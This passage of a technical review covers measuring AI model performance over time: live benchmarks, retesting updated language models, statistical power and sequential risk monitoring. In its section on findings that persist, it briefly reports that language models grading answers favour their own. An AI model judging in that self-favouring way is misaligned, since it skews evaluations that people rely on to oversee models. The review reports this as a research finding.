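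Comparing models on shared rounds removes this bias, but a new model can still be lucky in its first few rounds. Meyer and colleagues gave each rating a 95% interval by replaying the rounds in 500 random orders. The intervals show how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds, but not how much it might change with different rounds. TS-Arena has since replaced the Elo rating with a score based on the ratio of two models' errors on each series, so the size of a win now counts. It also shows the range of ranks a model might hold, and withholds a rank until the model has four weeks of results and complete forecasts for at least half of the tasks since it joined.

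Wen and colleagues set stricter conditions for comparing two models, but over a shorter time. The models must share at least 30 completed forecasting tasks from five datasets, spread over at least seven days. On each task, a model gets half a point for the lower squared error and half a point for the lower CRPS. The benchmark averages these points within each dataset and then across datasets, so that a series with new data every few minutes doesn't outweigh a daily one. A model gets an official rank once it meets the conditions with at least three opponents. Its score is the average share of points it wins against each opponent, so a model that wins 62%, 55% and 58% against three opponents scores 58.3%.

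These rules allow a fair comparison of two models' forecasts, but the comparison reveals little about whether either model has become worse. If two evenly matched models decline together, each still wins half the time. Seven shared days are also too few to show how a change of season affects the models' forecasts. To study temporal robustness, an evaluator has to follow the same models over many months and compare each with a reference that doesn't go out of date.

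### How far live benchmarks agree

Four foundation models appear in all three live benchmarks, in the same or closely related versions. The table ranks them only against each other.

| Evaluation | Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Impermanent, to February 2026 | CRPS | TimesFM, Moirai, TiRex, Chronos-2 |
| Impermanent, to February 2026 | MASE | TiRex, TimesFM, Moirai, Chronos-2 |
| TS-Arena, run afterwards on 2025 | Elo from MASE | Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai, TimesFM |
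| LiveHouse-TS, main results | RMSE | TimesFM, Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai |
| LiveHouse-TS, main results | CRPS | Moirai, TiRex, Chronos-2, TimesFM |
| LiveHouse-TS, shared tasks only | CRPS | Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai, TimesFM |

Chronos-2 ranks first on energy data and last on GitHub activity, and TimesFM has the opposite ranks on CRPS. These differences can't be attributed to drift, because the benchmarks differ in their series, scores and dates all at once. Most of the gaps are also small. In TS-Arena, the intervals of all four models overlap, and on the shared tasks in LiveHouse-TS, Chronos-2 and TiRex differ by only 0.3 percentage points overall. Models this close easily swap ranks, as the leading image classifiers did on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

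The larger gaps are steadier. All four models beat the classical methods on average in Impermanent and the simple baselines in TS-Arena, and also do so in LiveHouse-TS on RMSE. A buyer can therefore rely on a good fixed benchmark to find this leading group. Live results on the buyer's own kind of data are more useful for choosing within the group than a general leaderboard, whether fixed or live.

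## When the model changes and the questions do not

The forecasting models in live benchmarks have fixed weights, but a company can update an online language model between two tests. Many people who retest language models are looking for such updates, so they ask the same questions each time to keep everything else constant. Researchers often call what they find "drift", though here the change is in the model rather than the data.

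### Four combinations

An evaluator can keep the model fixed or let it change, and can do the same with the questions.

| | Same questions each time | New questions each time |
|---|---|---|
| Same model each time | Random variation between runs, or a change in the marking or software | Robustness to drift, if the new questions are no harder |
| Model may have changed | The effect of the change in the model | Both effects together |

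In a hypothetical example, a company updates its model between January and June. The evaluator still has access to the old version and tests both versions on questions from both months.

| | January questions | June questions |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 80% | 70% |
| June version | 84% | 78% |

The January version scored ten points lower on the June questions. Only this comparison, of one fixed model on old and new data, measures robustness to drift. The update raised the score on the old questions by four points (first column). Someone who tests the company's current model with new questions each time sees 80% in January and 78% in June, and might conclude that the model is robust when the update made up for most of the loss.

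The evaluator can measure the ten-point loss only if the January version is still available in June. Using the same model name doesn't guarantee this, because the provider can point that name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the second test showed the opposite balance between helpful and harmful behavior from the first.

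Companies also offer snapshots, versions meant to stay the same, but withdraw them after a while. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried on August 17, 2026. One of the retired models was Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, so anyone with a copy can still run it. Models with public weights are therefore a safer choice for a study that will last for years.

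### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of a changing model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers recognized as prime | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
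| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programs that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The programming result depends on what counts as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only, but the June versions added marks that chat windows use to display code, which stopped the programs from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4 scored higher in June than in March, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 50 problems. In a separate test of following instructions, the share of GPT-4's answers in the required form fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mainly because the June version capitalized the first letter.

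Formatting could also make the newer version look better. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program that used a language model to search Wikipedia. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with the newer one. The March version sometimes found the right answer but presented it in a form that the program couldn't read.

An average score can hide many changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop of 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right.

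Some answers would have changed without any update, because language models generate text partly at random. To measure this, Chen and colleagues put the same opinion-survey questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed 2.8% of the time between the two runs of the March version and 7.0% between the two runs of the June version. They differed 27% of the time between the March and June versions, so most of that difference came from the update.

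Snapshots have known dates, but the public ChatGPT service could change without notice. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked the service's scores on standard datasets over several months. On a reading-comprehension dataset, its score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Across the datasets, scores changed notably between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable from April to June. This pattern suggests updates to the service, because the questions had not changed.

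### A test made up only of primes

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could get every question right by always answering "prime", without doing any mathematics, so the drop from 97.6% to 2.4% may not have been the collapse in mathematical ability that it looked like.

Suppose a share p of the numbers in a test are prime, and a model answers "prime" with probability g whatever the number is. Then

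accuracy = p·g + (1 − p)(1 − g)

If all the numbers are prime, p is 1 and the accuracy is g. A change in the model's default answer from "prime" to "composite" then looks like a total loss of ability. If half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% for every value of g, as it should be for a model that is guessing.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March version almost always classified them as prime and its June version almost always classified them as composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models often wrote out reasoning steps without carrying them out. When GPT-4 was given 19,997, for example, its answer listed the possible divisors and ruled them all out without testing any. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

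The critics are right about the original test, but their conclusion about the four versions goes too far. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test when they revised their paper, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the later one. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right about roughly 70% of the composites, so it wasn't just guessing.

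The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have such a factor, so they tested only the hardest few percent. GPT-4's March version could apparently recognize many easy composites but few hard ones.

The June version did no better than guessing even on the mixed set, but that doesn't prove that the update removed an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behavior, which companies adjust afterwards through cheaper training. The June version no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to think step by step, and it might have done better with another prompt.

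Another test by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a range, which are those that eventually reach 1 when you keep replacing a number with the sum of its squared digits. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The update had removed most of the benefit of asking for reasoning, and the June version usually answered that there was one happy number.

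Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, for someone whose software relied on the old behavior, it made little difference whether the model had lost the ability or just needed a new prompt. A frozen panel keeps the prompts fixed too, so its score can drop because those prompts no longer work well.

### LiveNerf and Claude Opus 5.5

People have complained since 2023 that companies quietly weaken their models after release. In September 2026, a developer who writes as NinjaHawk began an open project called LiveNerf to test whether this was happening to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The first results appeared in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026).

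NinjaHawk started with 2,336 questions from existing benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and asked the model each one four times. About 97% of the questions were useless for detecting small changes, because the model got them always right or always wrong. NinjaHawk built a fixed panel from 78 questions that the model sometimes missed, and has asked it those questions every day since September 24, about two and a half days after the model's release. The prompts, the marking and the software around the model all stay the same.

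| Period | Accuracy | Estimated change from the baseline | Median length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 58.4% | – | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points (standard error 1.8) | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points (standard error 1.8) | 594 |

Neither change reached the threshold that NinjaHawk had set in advance. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more in a ten-day period, so it could easily have missed a real drop of four points. The 95% interval for the latest period runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 2.0. LiveNerf is still clearer about its limits than the earlier work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews several studies of changing models and notes that none of them states the smallest change it could detect.

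The 6.6-point figure applies only to this panel, which exaggerates small changes by design. A drop of that size is equivalent to getting about five more of the 78 questions wrong, or 0.2% of the original 2,336 if results on the rest stay the same. The test is therefore more sensitive to small changes on such questions than the figure suggests. But the panel contains no long conversations or programming projects, so it can't rule out a decline in those.

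NinjaHawk made the model worse to test whether the panel would detect a known change. Lowering the model's reasoning effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points (standard error 3.9), and lowering it to low reduced accuracy by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5). Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 reduced accuracy by 3.8 points (standard error 6.3). These trials used fewer samples than the ten-day periods, and none of the three drops is statistically clear.

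Output length changed much more clearly than accuracy did. Measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, the output was 26% shorter at medium effort, 62% shorter at low effort and about 23% shorter with the older model. A 26% cut would have lowered the daily median from 588 tokens to about 435, but the median stayed close to 600. Output length therefore gives better evidence than the accuracy scores do that Anthropic had not reduced the model's effort on these questions. Anthropic could still have made other changes that don't affect the length of the answers.

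The panel also has many faulty questions. In a review of 80 questions, including two that NinjaHawk later excluded, eight seemed to have the wrong stored answer and about 30 were ambiguous. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently tends to select faulty ones, because a model's answers to an unclear question can vary even when its ability hasn't changed. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that improves will lose points. NinjaHawk documented the faults but kept the panel unchanged, since removing questions partway through would have made the periods harder to compare.

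### How long findings about language models last

Researchers can also put old questions to a succession of models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in every model, divided it by the effect in the original paper, and fitted a trend by release date. They called a finding "expired" if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by the end of September 2026.

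| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In one expired finding, from a 2023 study, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is measured as this percentage, the finding expires when the trend drops to 11%. Most of the expired findings are failures that newer models have overcome, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. The findings that have persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences and judgment. For example, models that grade answers now favor their own more strongly than the original study found.

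These results show a trend across different models ordered by release date, so they don't measure the robustness of any single model. The version of ChatGPT that invented references in 2023 would presumably still invent them if someone ran it today, because its weights would be the same. A finding can also expire while some individual models still show a strong effect, since the verdict depends on the trend.

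The study helps readers decide how far to trust a general statement about language models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion is still supported after models and the systems around them have changed. It recommends that researchers identify the exact system they tested and date their claims. In one paper it audited, the newest model tested was about 287 days old, although the journal had accepted the paper only three days before publication. Turner (2026), commenting on Queen and Zou's study, describes an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o alone, a model from 2024.

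### A frozen panel beside fresh questions

If a model may change between evaluations, an evaluator can test it each time on both a frozen panel and a set of fresh questions. In the invented example, the January questions become the panel. In June, the current version scores 84% on the panel, four points higher than in January, which shows that the model was updated. It scores 78% on the fresh questions, so it does six points worse on new material than on old.

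Those six points are fewer than the ten that the January version lost because the update added four points on the old questions and eight on the new ones, as we would expect if the company had trained the model on more recent data. A frozen panel therefore doesn't fully replace access to the old version, since the comparison understates how much the old version would have lost if an update helps more on new material. The remaining gap may also come from harder questions, which the evaluator can check with a retrained reference model if one is available.

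The panel has to resemble the fresh questions for this comparison to work. LiveNerf's panel would be unsuitable because NinjaHawk chose questions near the limit of the model's ability, where a small change has a large effect. A random sample of the first round's questions is a better control, although it will be less sensitive to small changes.

A frozen panel also becomes less reliable with age. Some of its answers go out of date, so it should contain only questions whose answers are unlikely to change. Contamination is a bigger problem, because an updated model's training data may include the panel. Memorized questions widen the apparent gap between old and new material, and they can also hide a decline. Suppose the update reduced the model's accuracy on questions it hasn't memorized from 80% to 75%, but the June version has memorized a fifth of the panel. Its panel score is then 0.2 ×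 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, the same as in January.

Keeping the panel private reduces this risk, but a company that runs the model still receives the questions whenever the evaluator asks them. The evaluator can hold back a second panel, drawn at random from the same pool of questions, and use it only occasionally. If the score rises on the first panel but not on the second, the model has probably learned the first panel's questions.

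Another option is to ask each round's new questions again in the next round and then retire them. Consecutive rounds then share some questions, and no question stays in use for long. The drawback is that comparing the first round with the tenth requires a chain of nine comparisons between consecutive rounds, each with its own sampling error.

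## Telling a real change from chance

A model's score varies between evaluations even when neither the model nor the kind of data has changed, because each round uses different items and language models answer partly at random. An evaluator who tests often enough will eventually see a drop caused by chance alone. This is the last difficulty for premise 4, and addressing it takes more data than a single comparison.

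### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of showing a significant change when nothing has changed. If nothing changes all year, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false alarm. With weekly tests, that chance rises to 93%.

A common industry practice is to rerun a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of recent results whenever a new result arrives. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time on streams of results in which nothing had changed.

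The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of twelve monthly tests uses about 0.4%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's less strict version. Holm's method compares the smallest of twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The library applies the correction to every pair of models, including pairs a user might prefer not to report. Both corrections require knowing how many tests there will be, which is awkward for someone who plans to monitor a model indefinitely.

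All of this assumes that the evaluator has estimated chance variation correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With errors that far off, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 24% to 43% of the time.

Treating related questions as independent is a common cause of standard errors that are too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Daily Oracle, which takes up to four questions from each news article,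 could have the same problem.

### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ and collects n new items for each evaluation. The required number is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 fresh items at each evaluation. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, it rises to about 5,100. An evaluator with only 1,000 items each time can reliably detect a fall of about five points but will often miss a smaller one.

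A frozen panel needs far fewer items because the evaluator can compare the results question by question. Some questions are hard and some are easy, but each one is equally hard both times, so this variation cancels out. What remains depends on d, the share of questions on which the result changes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 7% of the questions go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three points and d is 11%. About 950 questions are then enough, a third of the number needed with fresh questions. But measuring how one model copes with new material requires fresh questions, so the smaller number isn't enough for that. Even a frozen panel leaves a lot of uncertainty if it has few questions, as LiveNerf's standard errors of 1.8 points showed.

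Even on new material, two models can be compared more precisely if both answer the same items. If two models are each about 80% accurate and each answers a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.8 points. If they share the items and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, it is 1.0 point. To find out whether one model has lost more than the other since the last evaluation, the evaluator subtracts the old gap from the new one. The standard error of this change is 1.4 points with shared items and 2.5 points with separate ones. Sharing items also reduces the effect of unusually difficult items, because they lower both scores. An evaluator can therefore need fewer fresh items to tell which of two models is more robust than to measure how far each has fallen.

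Miller recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and in one example calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure is based on cutting the variance of the difference by a third, but the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 halves it, so 727 questions would be enough.

Asking each question several times also helps with models that answer partly at random. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once nearly halves the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analyzed millions of answers and found that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Repeating questions can therefore be a good use of a limited budget, especially when new questions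 are expensive to write.

### A bound that holds at every step

People who run a model often want to check its error rate continuously. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't suitable for this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single calculation at a sample size chosen in advance. If someone recalculates the interval after every new item and acts on the first worrying result, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value keeps growing.

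A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each new observation, that satisfies

P(C_t contains the true value for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

The probability that any interval in the series misses the true value is therefore at most α, however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. This guarantee requires wider intervals. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 observations, the formula's 95% interval is 0.26 wide, about twice the 0.12 of an ordinary interval.

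Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to decide when a model's risk has risen too far. Their method works for any loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the rise in risk that would be acceptable, and the acceptable probabilities of error for the two bounds, δ₀ and δ₁.
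2. Use the original test to calculate an upper bound U on the original risk R₀. The bound may be wrong with probability δ₀.
3. After each new labeled item or batch, calculate a lower bound L_t on the running risk, the average risk from the start of monitoring up to step t. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it is ever wrong is at most δ₁.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

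If the running risk never rises by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁, even if monitoring continues for years and the data keep changing.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound for step 2:

U = R̂₀ + √(ln(1/δ₀) / 2n)

With n = 1,000 test items and δ₀ = 0.025, the margin is 4.3 points. If the model got 10% of the test items wrong, U is 14.3%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm then goes off when L_t exceeds 19.3%.

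This margin can hide a real increase in error. If the error rate rises from 10% to 18%, it is well past the tolerance, but L_t will almost certainly stay below 18% and never reach 19.3%. More monitoring doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the original test, with which later results are compared. An original test of 10,000 items would reduce the margin to 1.4 points. Bounds that account for how much the losses actually vary also help. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they gave a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 items.

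### Why only harmful shifts should raise an alarm

Many tests for drift look for any change in the data, even though some changes may not affect the model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of label shift in which one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of cases. If the classes are easy to tell apart, a good classifier makes hardly any mistakes before or after the change. An alarm would only lead someone to retrain or withdraw a model that still works.

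How serious a change in the data looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits and monitored it on altered versions of the images, allowing error to rise by up to ten points. They showed results for blurring the image, drawing a zigzag across it and moving the digit to a different position. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Seegmiller and Preum similarly found that the size of a shift in chatbot prompts poorly predicted how much performance fell.

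They also tried a method that tests whether the data still look like independent draws from one distribution. It responded in much the same way to slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless, even though they had adapted it to use the model's mistakes. Such a method also tends to lose its signal over time because it comes to treat the new distribution as normal.

### How a good record delays the alarm

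The running risk reacts slowly to a change, like the plain average in prequential evaluation. If the error rate rises by 10 points after step 50 and stays there, the running average at step 100 includes 50 good steps and 50 bad ones, so it has risen by only 5 points. In general, a rise of Δ after step T lifts the running average at step t by

Δ × (t − T) / t

With a rise of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, the average doesn't reach the tolerance until t = 2T. A model that has worked well for 50 weeks can therefore perform badly for another 50 before the running risk passes the limit, and after 200 good weeks the delay can be 200 weeks. The margins in the two bounds delay the alarm further.

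Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running average. Their method is like gambling against the claim that the risk is acceptable. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after t items has

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − r)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − r)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − r))

Here z_i is the loss on item i, r is the highest acceptable risk, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing item i. The alarm goes off when M_t reaches 1/δ. As long as the risk stays at or below r, no way of betting makes money on average, and the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ.

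If r is 10% and every bet is λ = 2, each mistake by the model multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct answer by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. At 30%, the money typically grows by about 16% per item and reaches 10, the alarm level for δ = 0.1, after about 15 items.

But a long good period still delays the alarm, because the gambler first has to win back earlier losses. Using only the most recent results shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. Timans and colleagues tried this with a one-year window on the satellite images from *Wild-Time*. Their method raised the alarm sooner than the other methods that control false alarms. Simply comparing the running average with the limit raised some alarms too early.

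Shekhar and Ramdas use another method, whose detection delay does not grow with the length of the good period. At each step, they calculate one confidence sequence forwards from the first result and another backwards from the latest, and they raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The expected delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In one simulated run, the average shifted by 0.4 standard deviations after step 800, and the alarm came at step 1,264.

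However, their guarantee about false alarms is weaker. It limits how often false alarms happen on average, but doesn't make it unlikely that one will ever happen. With α = 0.001, the average time to a false alarm is at least about 500 steps. That may be acceptable if alarms are easy to check, but not if every alarm takes a medical model out of service.

Averaging over different kinds of input can also hide a problem. Li simulated a mild decline in quality limited to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a single monitor for all topics never did, even when a strong language model checked 30% of the items. More monitors mean more chances of a false alarm, so each one needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

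### When correct answers are scarce

All these methods need the correct answers for at least some of the new items. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use answers that arrive late, but then the alarm is late too. A lender that waits a year to find out who repaid a loan can't use this year's loans to detect a problem until next year. Experts may be able to supply answers sooner, but only for a small share of the items.

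In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few correct answers with many that another model supplies. In an invented example, experts check 100 of a model's answers, while a second model checks those 100 and another 1,500.

1. The second model marks 16% of the 1,500 answers as wrong.
2. On the 100 answers that both checked, the experts mark 20% as wrong and the second model marks 14%, so the second model's figure is 6 points too low.
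3. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 16% + 6 points = 22%.

If the experts and the second model disagree about 8 of the 100 answers, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.9 points. With the experts' checks alone, it would be 4.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues also use a weight η to control how much the estimate relies on the second model:

estimate = η × (machine-marked error on the unlabeled items) + (true error on the labeled items) − η × (machine-marked error on the labeled items)

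The two machine-marked terms cancel on average, however good or bad the second model is, so its mistakes don't bias the estimate. The weight can change over time but must depend only on earlier data. The method then calculates the same kinds of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas do and raises an alarm under the same rule.

This argument requires the labeled items to come from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, so a correction based on them may be wrong for the applicants it turned down. Checking a random sample of items, when possible, avoids this problem.

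In the experiments, each step supplied one labeled item and 15 unlabeled ones. In the first, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the photographs. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labeled items at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised it during the experiment.

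In the second experiment, they monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions from several benchmarks and switched to harder questions from step 200. The true risk passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 for labeled items alone. Better machine-made answers shortened the delay more. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied them, the alarm came at about step 450, a delay of about 170 steps compared with about 250 for labeled items alone. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B supplied them, it came at about step 509.

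These gains are useful but fairly modest, and the delays are still long. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in their main experiments, which is high for a system whose alarms might lead someone to replace a model. A stricter limit would delay the alarm further. A poor second model can even make the monitor slower than one that uses only the labeled items, because the bounds must cover a wider range of possible estimates. Adjusting η largely prevents this by giving the machine-made answers less weight when they are uninformative.

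### Monitoring without any labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a model after release without needing correct answers, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model on old labeled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They then choose a threshold that separates likely large errors from small ones, and track how often the predicted error on new inputs exceeds it.

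The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In their experiments on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it never explained more than 30% of the variation in errors on the original data. It still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors in the new data, and usually no more than a quarter of the items it flagged were false positives. But the researchers created the shifts by removing most of one group from the training data and gradually bringing it back, which made the test favorable because the difficult inputs belonged to a group the second model could learn to recognize.

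The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that harmless inputs don't exceed the threshold more often than before, which nobody can check without labels. Like other label-free methods, this one can't detect a pure concept shift. Zhang and colleagues' method would eventually detect a large enough shift of this kind, because even one true answer per step provides some evidence of it. But when they extended it to cases where labels arrive only at some steps, they had to use a label-free method, with its assumptions, for the steps in between.

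Many companies have a language model judge the quality of every answer and treat its verdicts as correct. If the provider updates the judge, the scores can fall even though the monitored system hasn't changed. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means that the judge has changed, because the answers and the human scores stay the same.

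When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, this check identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt lowered the scores, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off close together, the rule always attributes the change to the judge, so it would misattribute a real decline that coincided with an update to the judge. Someone would then have to check a sample of the new answers by hand.

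## How often to evaluate, and what past stability says about the future

According to premise 5, past scores are some evidence about future ones. But a score can stay the same either because the model handled changes in the data or because the data hardly changed. Only the first is evidence of robustness, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which happened.

### Four forms of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) classifies drift into four types by how it unfolds. Sudden drift happens all at once, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many small steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one takes over. For example, a reader of property news may shift from houses to holiday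 homes but keep going back to houses for some time. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as in fashion. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the same four types and adds that incremental drift has no clear boundary between old and new. A single odd reading isn't drift and isn't a reason to retrain a model.

Evaluations at fixed intervals work best for incremental drift, because little harm builds up between tests. They also detect gradual drift, although scores may fluctuate while the old and new patterns alternate. A sudden, lasting change shows up at the next evaluation, but the model makes extra mistakes until then. A temporary change may start and end between tests and be missed. If it lasts 30 days and the evaluator tests every 90 days, the chance that a test falls within it is one in three.

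A fixed testing schedule can miss recurring drift if every test falls at the same point in the cycle. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models that predict surgical complications from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy varied with the seasons, even though its developers had considered the month of surgery as an input. Testing it only in January each year would have missed this variation.

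### Stable scores in quiet years

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate which of its more than five million primary-care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined its scores from each December from 2016 to 2020 and classified the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of correct and incorrect classifications.

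| Scores from December | All patients who went into hospital or died | High-risk patients who did | Share of these cases that the algorithm had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in performance between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalized or died had fallen to 14.3%, from 18.3% in 2016, which they estimate meant 18,288 additional false alarms. The Veterans Health Administration began using the algorithm in January 2019, so the drop began with the first December scores after its introduction.

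The stable scores up to 2018 were poor evidence of how the algorithm would perform later, because the data had hardly changed in those years. Kolla and colleagues found no notable shift in the algorithm's inputs between 2016 and 2018. Most of the shifts came between 2019 and 2020, in inputs such as office visits, telehealth and hospital stays, and they attribute these shifts to the pandemic.

The algorithm did not become much worse at telling patients apart, though. It always flags a tenth of patients, so

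share of flags that are correct = share of cases flagged × frequency of cases / 10%

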